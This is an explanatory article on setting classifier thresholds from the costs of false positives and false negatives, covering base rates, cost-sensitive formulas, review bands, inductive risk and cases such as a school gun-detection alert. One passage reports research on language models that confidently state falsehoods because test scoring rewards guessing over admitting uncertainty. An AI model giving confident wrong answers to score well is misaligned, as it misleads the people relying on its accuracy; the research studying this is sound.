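# Matching acceptable error rates to the cost of mistakes in automated classification

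## What are a classifier's errors, and what does a threshold do?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. The most common kind answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or whether an object in a camera image is a gun. Banks, email providers, schools and armies run classifiers on far more cases than their staff could examine, and the programs get some of those cases wrong. The tolerable error rate is the highest rate of a given mistake that the people responsible accept for a given action. It depends on the consequences of the answer, so it should be lower for a missile strike, which can't be undone, than for a spam filter, where the owner can move a misfiled email back to the inbox.

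The problem is older than machine learning. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, listed some of its forms: whether a cancer is present, whether a suitcase contains explosives, whether an approaching plane is coming to attack a ship. They argued that the same process underlies all of these diagnoses. A person or device weighs evidence that is usually ambiguous, then chooses yes or no.

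### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers first give each case a score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that vendors often present as the system's confidence. A separate rule then turns the score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. In the notation of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the system flags a case x if s(x) ≥ τ and lets it pass if s(x) < τ, where s(x) is the score and τ the threshold. Logistic regression, a standard method for producing scores, is therefore not strictly a classifier until someone chooses τ.

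Changing the threshold can change how an email is classified, even when the email and the model stay the same. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

Much software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns against leaving it there. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain tomorrow?) from the decision problem (should I take an umbrella?), and gives the example of an insurance company for which the best threshold was about 0.02. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and a short formula connects the two.

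Some organizations fix a quota instead. A fraud team that can examine 500 payments a day can take the 500 highest scores, so the threshold changes with the day's traffic. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), a paper on how to evaluate classifiers, analyzes this practice alongside fixed thresholds and thresholds that follow costs. It concludes that a scoring model has a meaningful expected loss only once someone has specified how the threshold will be chosen. An error rate quoted by a vendor is therefore incomplete without the threshold used to measure it.

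A classifier's score can be read as a probability if the classifier is well calibrated. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* gives the usual definition: of the cases that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.8, about 80% belong to the category. Many classifiers are not well calibrated, and even one that is may not be useful. The lecture notes *Calibration, Imbalanced Data* describe a model that assigns a probability of 50% to every case in a collection where half the cases are positive. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

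### A million messages

Suppose a mail service handles 1,000,000 messages, and 1,000 of them are bad, meaning they carry malware or are designed to steal passwords. The base rate, which is the share of all messages that are bad, is 0.1%. The service runs a detector that flags 95% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Every message then falls into one of four groups.

| | Bad messages | Harmless messages | Total |
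|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 998,001 (true negatives) | 998,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless message that it flags, and a false negative is a bad message that it lets through. Three rates describe how often it errs, and they differ in what they divide by:

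- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that it flags rightly: 950 of 1,949, or about 49%.

Slightly more than half of the detector's flags are wrong, even though its recall is 95% and its false positive rate is only 0.1%. Harmless messages outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so 0.1% of the harmless messages is slightly more than 95% of the bad ones. A person whose message has been flagged wants to know the precision, which can't be calculated from recall and the false positive rate without the base rate.

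The detector's precision depends on how common bad messages are, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. If 100,000 of the million messages were bad, it would raise 95,000 true flags and 900 false ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 10 were bad, it would raise nine or ten true flags and roughly 1,000 false ones, and its precision would drop to about 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can rate a useless program above the detector. The detector answers correctly on 998,951 messages out of a million, so it is 99.895% accurate. A program that never flags anything is right about all 999,000 harmless messages, so it is 99.900% accurate, even though its recall is zero. Its precision is undefined because, as Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* points out, calculating it would mean dividing by the number of flags, which is zero.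 Google advises developers to avoid accuracy for datasets this imbalanced.

Researchers often use accuracy anyway. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. Besides the problem with lopsided data, they object that accuracy counts every mistake equally, so anyone who maximizes it assumes, perhaps without noticing, that false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

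### Moving the threshold

A mail service can raise the threshold if 999 false positives are too many, or lower it if 50 missed messages are too many. The figures below are invented, but a good detector would behave roughly this way.

| Threshold | Bad messages caught | Bad messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 850 | 150 | 100 | 89% |
| Original | 950 | 50 | 999 | 49% |
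| Lenient | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |

Each step toward a more lenient threshold catches more bad messages but also flags more harmless ones. Moving from the strict threshold to the original one adds about nine false positives for each additional bad message caught, while moving from the original to the lenient one adds about 225.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other because the scores of good and bad cases overlap. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), an article for general readers by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high fluid pressure in the eye. In its hypothetical population, a pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye and a pressure above 40 always means disease, but readings in between occur in both groups, so no cut-off in that range eliminates both errors. A cut-off of 10 finds virtually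 every case but wrongly flags a great many healthy people. A cut-off of 20 still finds 90% of the diseased eyes but wrongly flags half of the healthy ones. A cut-off of 35 wrongly flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with the disease.

Swets and colleagues give example numbers for a smaller change in threshold in breast cancer screening. Suppose radiologists who act on a 5% probability of cancer find 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act on a 2% probability instead, they find 95% and alarm 50%. The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers per 100 women who have the disease and causes 30 more false alarms per 100 women who do not. Because healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer in any screening program, the extra false alarms affect far more people than the extra detections. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how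 harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, which the test does not measure.

Reducing both errors at once takes a better classifier or more information, so that the two groups' scores overlap less. In one experiment described by Swets and colleagues, radiologists in community hospitals read mammograms as they usually did. Months later they read the same images with a checklist drawn up by specialists, and a statistical rule converted their ratings into a probability of cancer. Those who took the probability into account became as accurate as the specialists. A mail service might get a similar gain by checking whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. If the check brought recall to 98% and the false positive rate to 0.01%, the detector would miss 20 bad messages instead of 50 and wrongly flag 100 harmless ones instead of 999.

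An ROC curve, a type of graph first used to evaluate radar in the Second World War, plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a system to a different point on its curve, while improving the classifier produces a new curve, closer to the corner where recall is 100% and there are no false positives.

### The same flag, four consequences

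Suppose four organizations each run a detector with the same figures as the original example: a million cases, 950 true flags, 999 false flags and 50 misses.

The first is an email provider whose spam filter moves flagged messages to a separate folder. The filter puts 999 legitimate messages there, where their recipients may find them late or not at all. A bank uses a fraud engine that scores each card payment before the bank approves it and holds those above the threshold. The engine holds an honest payment from each of 999 customers, who then have to call the bank or find another card.

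A threat classifier looks for signs of danger in camera footage, luggage scans or personal records. If armed police responded to every flag, they would confront innocent people 999 times, each time with some chance of injury or death. A targeting system picks out people, vehicles or buildings as possible targets. If every flag led to a strike, there would be 999 strikes on people or objects that were not real targets.

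Many targeting systems are decision support systems, software that recommends actions for a person to approve or reject. How well this works is in dispute. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting program, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that such systems may work faster than people can authenticate the results.

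All four organizations have the same error rate, but a false positive can cause anything from a late reply to a death, depending on the organization. The harm from the 50 misses varies almost as widely, from an unwanted advertisement in an inbox to an attacker whom nobody stops.

Institutions sometimes reuse a threshold for a new purpose without asking whether the harm from errors has changed. Early HIV tests had thresholds meant for screening donated blood, where a false positive meant throwing away a good pint. Laboratories then used the same tests and thresholds to diagnose people, so a false positive meant telling an uninfected person to come back for further testing. Swets and colleagues criticized this practice because it didn't account for the difference in harm.

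### Score, decision and action

In the four examples, a flag led straight to a consequence. Real systems have more steps, so it helps to distinguish three things. The score is the number the classifier gives a case. The decision is the yes or no that a threshold or a person bases on the score. The action is what somebody then does about the case.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, software that searches camera footage for guns raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland. He had been eating Doritos while waiting with friends for a ride home. A lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026 alleges that the software, which the school district uses and the company Omnilert makes, put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Even if that score was well calibrated, one in ten alerts with the same score would show no gun.

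The decision to cancel the alert was correct and quick. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police representative had canceled it by 7:06. Under the district's rules, the cancellation ended the matter. But at 7:17 the principal, who received alerts only for awareness, reported this one to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The students allege that police drew their guns, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them.

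Statistics about such systems can mix up the same three things. The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. But according to Matthews, Maryland's education inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can thus justify a second look without justifying sending officers, so a false positive rate means little unless we know which step it measures.

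A threshold above 0.9 would have suppressed the Kenwood alert, but also the alert for every real gun that scored below the threshold. The inspector general looked for the fault in how the alert was handled after it was sent. Staff who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could miss the notice that an alert had been canceled, and school procedures allowed canceled alerts to reach the police as live threats. The inspector general recommended changes to the notifications and more staff training.

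## How does the cost of a mistake set the threshold?

Suppose a classifier is well calibrated, so that its score p is the probability that a case really is spam, fraud, a threat or a target. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system acts on the case, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. If it leaves the case alone, the average cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

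(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use it in this form and note that multiplying both costs by the same number leaves it unchanged. An organization therefore needs only the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative, and doesn't have to put a price on either mistake. If the cost ratio is k, the threshold is k / (k + 1), and the system should act when the odds that the case is real are better than k to 1.

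| Cost ratio | Threshold | Mix of cases exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 real case for each harmless one |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 real cases for each harmless one |
| 999 | 0.999 | 999 real cases for each harmless one |
| 1 to 1,000 | about 0.001 | 1 real case for every 1,000 harmless ones |

The common default threshold of 0.5 is right only when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. If a false alarm is 999 times as bad as a miss, the system should not act even on a case with a 99% chance of being harmful, because the threshold is 99.9%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act even on cases that are almost certainly harmless, as airport staff do when they open a suitcase because of a smudge on the X-ray.

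The threshold is the lowest score worth acting on, not the average score of the cases acted on. Three flags scored 0.99 and one scored 0.63 average 0.9, which looks acceptable at a cost ratio of 9, but the system should not have acted on the case scored 0.63. An organization that targets an average precision will usually act on too many weak cases, because the strong ones raise the average.

The formula also works only with probabilities, not with scores that merely rank cases from less to more suspicious (Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues, 2021, *To Do or Not to Do*). Some classifiers rank cases well but give scores too close to 0 or 1. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends finding by experiment which of their scores corresponds to the desired probability.

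### When correct decisions have costs too

A bank gains something when it stops a fraudulent payment, and it also gains when it approves an honest one and collects a fee. Elkan's general formula allows for this. Let C_TP be the cost of correctly acting on a real case and C_TN the cost of correctly leaving a harmless one alone, with benefits entered as negative costs. The threshold becomes

(C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

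Each difference is how much more a mistake costs than the correct decision for the same case. Both should be positive. If acting on a harmless case cost less than leaving it alone, for example, the bank could act on every case and wouldn't need a classifier.

Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent more fraud or help catch a criminal. Refusing an honest one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x dollars, and approving an honest one earns 2% of x. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are probably honest, and a single threshold for all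 payments would be wrong for most of them.

People who assign these costs can easily measure them from different baselines. A well-known German loan dataset comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so the lost profit of 1 should instead appear as a gain on repaid loans. The mistake distorts the bank's accounts but doesn't change its threshold, because under either set of costs the bank should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above one in six. If the bank counted the profit both as a cost of refusal and as a gain on repayment, however, the threshold would rise to two in seven, and the bank would make loans that lose money on average.

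Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Physicians' thresholds don't always match the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. Calculations put the threshold for treatment at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. Under the formula, the calculated thresholds imply that missing a case is 32 to 49 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have the disease, while the physicians' thresholds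 imply that it is one to four times as bad.

The physicians' estimates of how likely each harm was were similar to those in the medical literature, but they seem to have weighed the harms differently. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants gave when asked directly. The doctors may be too cautious about treating, or the calculation may leave out harms they have good reason to consider, such as the strain on a poorly funded clinic.

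### Adding a third option: further checking

So far the system could only act or do nothing. Most organizations can also take a closer look, at a price. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to decide. Suppose that checking a case costs r and always reveals the truth. The average costs are then (1 − p) × C_FP for acting, p × C_FN for ignoring the case, and r for checking it. Comparing them gives three rules:

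- Act without checking if p is above 1 − r/C_FP.
- Ignore the case if p is below r/C_FN.
- Check if p lies in between, in the review band.

If C_FP = 1,000, C_FN = 100 and r = 1, the threshold would be 0.91 without the option of checking. With checking, the system should ignore cases scored below 0.01, act on those above 0.999 and check the rest. For a case scored 0.95, acting costs 50 on average, ignoring it costs 95 and checking costs 1.

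More expensive mistakes justify more checking. If each mistake cost only 10, the review band would run from 0.1 to 0.9, and if each cost 2, there would be no band. The cost of a review, r, matters as much. Where reviewers are already busy, r is higher than their wages suggest, because each new case delays another. A wide band doesn't necessarily mean much work, because when the thing sought is rare, most cases may score below 0.01 and fall outside the band.

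The system only needs to determine which side of each edge p falls on, not its exact value. If checking costs a fifth as much as either mistake, the edges are at 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is then the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors near the edges do matter, however. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images when each category has its own threshold.

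A review band also catches only ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can give a novel case a very high score, so the band can miss it, and a system may need a separate test of how unfamiliar a case is.

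### Checkers who make mistakes

Real checkers are sometimes wrong. Let a be the share of real cases that a checker confirms and b the share of harmless cases that the checker clears. If the system follows the checker's answer, checking costs

r + p(1 − a)C_FN + (1 − p)(1 − b)C_FP

on average. The review band now starts at

[r + (1 − b)C_FP] / [a × C_FN + (1 − b)C_FP]

and ends at

[b × C_FP − r] / [b × C_FP + (1 − a)C_FN].

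de Rooij and colleagues give the same formulas for medical tests, without the cost of the test itself. For the example with C_FP = 1,000, C_FN = 100 and r = 1, the results are as follows.

| Share of real and of harmless cases the checker judges correctly | Review band |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 to 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.10 to 0.998 |
| 90% | 0.53 to 0.988 |
| 80% | 0.72 to 0.974 |

The lower edge rises steeply because, when a false positive is very costly, sending a case to a checker who is wrong 10% of the time can be worse than ignoring it. Ignoring a case scored 0.3 costs 30 on average. Sending it to that checker costs 74, of which 70 comes from harmless cases that the checker wrongly confirms.

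The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A reviewer who approves whatever the classifier flags clears no harmless cases, so b is 0 and the band disappears. The organization then pays for the review and gets the same result as acting immediately. It has to measure whether its real reviewers do better.

In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, clinicians decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, their answers implied that a rapid genetic test was worth using if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% the clinicians would start treatment without waiting for a test. The ranges differed, even though the disease and the test were the same, because a delay was more dangerous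 for the unstable patient.

### Telling a language model the price of an error

Language models can also decline to answer, but most tests don't reward this. A typical test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods.

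"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 0.5, 3 points if it is 0.75 and 9 points if it is 0.9. The test's designers choose the threshold and work out the penalty that makes it the best policy, instead of calculating the threshold from a given penalty.

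Because the instructions state the target, a tester can vary it and see whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. The method doesn't determine what the target should be. A wrong date in a pub quiz and a wrong drug dose would lose the same number of points unless someone set a stricter target for the dose question.

### Who sets the costs?

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how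 high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in that form.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician may want to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian may want it for pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" serves both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

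Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities, but he admitted that the objection was serious and might be fatal to his view.

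*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) developed the objection further. Before a regulator sees a result, scientists have already decided which methods to use, how to classify unclear data and which background assumptions to make, and each choice can make one kind of error more likely than another. A toxicologist who demands stronger statistical evidence before attributing cancers in laboratory animals to a chemical will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers.

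Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the debate to classifiers. Developers who train a model to minimize the total cost of its errors must choose those costs, and different choices produce different models from the same data. However, Karaca agrees with Jeffrey that once the model and the test data are fixed, measuring how well they fit involves no social values. Social values do enter the decision about whether the fit is good enough.

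Jeffrey's division of labor suits classifiers well. A vendor can supply calibrated probabilities, and each customer can choose a threshold that reflects how it will use them. That would have kept laboratories from diagnosing HIV with thresholds meant for donated blood. Elkan recommends much the same arrangement on technical grounds, with developers training the model on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, rather than altering the mix of training examples to reflect costs.

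Douglas's objection still applies to the labeling done before the model produces a score. If the people who label training images call every blurred dark object a gun, all the model's scores will be higher, and a customer who sees only the scores can't tell that this has happened. The customer needs to know how the labels were chosen as well as what the scores mean.

### Asking the people who would use the system

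One way to find the costs is to survey people. Kay, Patel and Kientz did this in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), asking 50 people about imaginary household and office systems. For each system, participants saw 16 scenarios that combined four levels of precision with four levels of recall, from 50% to 100%. The scenarios described accuracy in counts instead of percentages. In one, for example, an electricity monitor had recognized 8 of 10 uses of the clothes dryer and had reported the dryer twice when a different appliance was running. Participants then rated how acceptable the accuracy was, how useful the system would be and whether they would use it.

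Kay and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much weight people gave to precision, on a scale from 0 (only recall matters) to 1 (only precision matters). One group compared three applications. The weight was 0.49 for both the electricity monitor and an app for locating colleagues, but 0.30 for a burglar alarm that texted the owner. People accepted more false alarms from the burglar alarm in return for fewer missed intruders.

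Another group judged two versions of that alarm, which differed only in whether it texted the owner or called the police when it detected a stranger. The weight on precision was 0.42 for the text and 0.53 for the police call. The group was therefore less tolerant of false alarms when the consequence was more serious, as the threshold formula would predict.

The evidence for this difference is modest. The group had only 24 members, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.22, barely excluding zero. The systems were also hypothetical. In a follow-up about weather forecasts, 22 people rated the forecasts they used as more acceptable than hypothetical ones with the same accuracy. They were also less sensitive to differences in accuracy than their answers to the hypothetical questions suggested.

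The survey also covered only the alarm's prospective owners. A visiting relative whom the police mistake for a burglar might weigh the errors differently. The same problem arises whenever one organization chooses the threshold and other people suffer from the false positives. A threshold can be optimal for a bank, a school or an army but too low once the harm to everyone else is counted.

### Ten guilty persons

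In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

There are several objections to that reading. Blackstone compared numbers of people, and a ratio of errors isn't the same as a ratio of costs, a distinction DeKay drew in a 1996 article on standards of proof. Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt. A court with a threshold of 0.91 would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and no guilty person would go free. If each defendant had a 90% probability of guilt, the court would acquit them all, so about 900 guilty people would go free and no innocent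 person would be convicted. The same threshold can produce almost any ratio of errors, depending on the cases that come to trial.

The figure of 0.91 also assumes that correct verdicts have no value. If convicting a guilty person does as much good as acquitting one does harm, Elkan's formula lowers the threshold to 10/12, or 0.83. People have also proposed ratios other than ten to one. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, thought it better for five guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted, and Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. If correct verdicts have no value, these ratios would give thresholds of 0.83 and 0.99.

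A deeper objection is that a high probability of guilt may not be enough to justify a conviction. In a standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard take part in a riot, and nobody can tell which one did not. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict one on that basis, because none of the evidence is about that prisoner in particular. The same objection applies to classifiers, whose scores often reflect little more than how often similar people turned out to be guilty.

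### When nobody can agree on a price

An organization may be unable to say how many missed attacks are as bad as one wrongful arrest. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson offered a method that doesn't require that number. The organization caps the rate of one error, then chooses the test within that cap that makes the other error least often. For a classifier whose scores are already fixed, this means lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches the cap.

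For the mail detector with strict, original and lenient thresholds, a 0.1% cap on the false positive rate would select the original threshold without anyone having to compare a lost message with a stolen password. But the choice still implies a comparison. Moving from the strict threshold to the original adds 9 false positives for each additional bad message caught, and moving from the original to the lenient adds 225. Someone who prefers the original to both alternatives therefore behaves as if missing a bad message were between 9 and 225 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

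A cap is easier to agree on and audit than a cost ratio, but it can stop reflecting what people care about. If bad messages became much rarer, the detector would still meet the cap, but its precision would fall sharply. A cap on the false positive rate therefore needs to be paired with a minimum precision when each flag leads to something serious. Organizations can also cap the share of cases sent to review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the shares of real and harmless cases that a classifier may leave undecided, then looks for the best performance within those limits.

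Another approach ignores the probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey, discussing a version proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, called it a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise. Applied to a single case without any limit, the rule is of little use to a classifier, because if a false positive is worse than a false negative, the system would never act under this rule, however strong the evidence.

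Some moral philosophers reject this trade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights constrain what we may do to a person, even when violating them would prevent more violations elsewhere. On this view, no number of successful strikes can offset killing a person by mistake. One could try to express this in the formula by making C_FP infinite, but the threshold would then be 1. Since no classifier is ever certain, the system could never act, and by the same reasoning no court could ever convict.

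A more workable version of this view is that any serious action carries some risk of error, but people are owed certain protections before others expose them to that risk. These might include evidence about their own conduct, a chance to respond, or a careful attempt to verify who they are. A lower error rate can't replace these protections. They rule out some actions, and the cost ratio sets the threshold only for those that remain. A bank may hold a $1,000 payment over a 4% chance of fraud because the customer can call to have it released, but it could not have the customer jailed on the same 4% chance, however much fraud that would prevent.

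## Why does no single confidence threshold make a system safe?

If a system acts only on scores of 0.99 or more, and the scores are well calibrated, no more than about 1% of its actions will be mistakes. That rate can be far too high for one action and lower than necessary for another, depending on the consequences of a mistake. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the actual error rate can be much higher than 1%. Even a threshold that starts out safe can become unsafe if there is a change in the consequences of mistakes, the base rate, the number of cases, the calibration of the scores, the conditions of use or the accuracy of the records behind the system.

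### Costs

Under the cost formula, 0.99 is the right threshold when a false positive is 99 times as bad as a false negative. Few actions have exactly that ratio, and one system often serves several actions. Suppose face-matching software suggests that a man in a photograph is the person in a burglary video. If missing a real lead is ten times as bad as wasting a few minutes on a false one, a detective should look into any match with more than about a 9% chance of being right. If a wrongful arrest is 999 times as bad as a missed one, an arrest should require a 99.9% chance. A detective who used a threshold of 0.99 for both would ignore leads worth checking and make arrests with too high a risk of error.

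### Base rates

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of real and harmless cases, because it learns little about real cases from only a few examples. Its scores are then calibrated for a setting in which half of all cases are real. If only one case in 1,000 is real where the classifier is used, the same score corresponds to a much lower probability that a case is real.

The correction is easiest to do with odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the case is real. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the evidence in this case multiplied the odds by 99. In use, the odds before looking at any evidence are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are

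99 × 1/999 ≈ 0.099,

which is a probability of 0.099/1.099, or about 9%. More than nine in ten cases with a score of 0.99 would be harmless. In general, if s is the score, t the share of real cases in training and b the base rate in use,

correct odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)].

For a real probability of 99%, the score would have to be about 0.99999.

The correction assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that real and harmless cases each still look as they did in training. It also requires knowing the base rate, which may differ from town to town or week to week. Operators of intrusion alarms have long struggled with the same arithmetic.

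### A vandalism detector for Wikipedia

Belani (2009), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, tested the cost formula using two million edits by anonymous users, 43% of them vandalism. Belani trained a classifier on half of the edits, calibrated its scores, and compared the formula's threshold with the one that gave the lowest total cost on edits held back from training.

The best threshold in practice was consistently higher than the theoretical one. When a false positive was four times as bad as a miss, it was only slightly higher, at 0.808 instead of 0.8. But once a false positive was more than 30 times as bad, the best threshold was 1, which meant flagging nothing. The formula gives a threshold of only 0.968 for a cost ratio of 30 and 0.99 for a ratio of 99. Even the edits with the highest scores evidently included too many legitimate ones to justify flagging any.

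Some of those apparent mistakes may have been labeling errors. Belani counted an edit as vandalism if someone later restored an earlier version of the article, so vandalism that nobody reversed counted as legitimate.

Belani's results on a separate test set also let us calculate the effect of a different base rate. The left column below scales those results to 10,000 edits. The right column applies the same error rates to an imaginary wiki where only 5% of edits are vandalism. Both columns use the 0.808 threshold and weight a false positive four times as heavily as a miss.

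| | 43% vandalism | 5% vandalism |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism caught | 1,791 | 207 |
| Vandalism missed | 2,544 | 293 |
| Legitimate edits flagged | 282 | 473 |
| Precision | 86% | 30% |
| Total cost with the detector | 3,672 | 2,185 |
| Total cost of flagging nothing | 4,335 | 500 |

The detector is worth having on the first wiki, but on the second it does more than four times as much harm as having no detector, even though the model, the threshold and the harm from each mistake are the same.

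### Volume

If 1% of a system's actions are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions and 100,000 in 10 million. The benefits also grow with the number of actions, but the harm can grow faster, because each mistake can do more harm when there are many others. For example, an appeals office that can correct 10 wrongly closed accounts can't correct 100,000, so people at the back of the queue suffer for longer. Some mistakes are also so bad that the public will tolerate only a certain number of them, whatever the benefits.

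A single decision can also involve many comparisons, each of which could produce an error. Live facial recognition compares each passer-by's face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, so a longer list creates more chances of a false match. In 2023 the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested software that two British police forces were using. Computer Weekly reported that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software would falsely match one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. If 300,000 people walked past the cameras, the police could expect about 5 false matches with the shorter list and 50 with the longer one.

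### Calibration

A threshold of 0.99 offers little protection if the system is right only 80% of the time when it assigns a score of 0.99. The organization would think it was requiring odds of 99 to 1 but would be accepting odds of 4 to 1.

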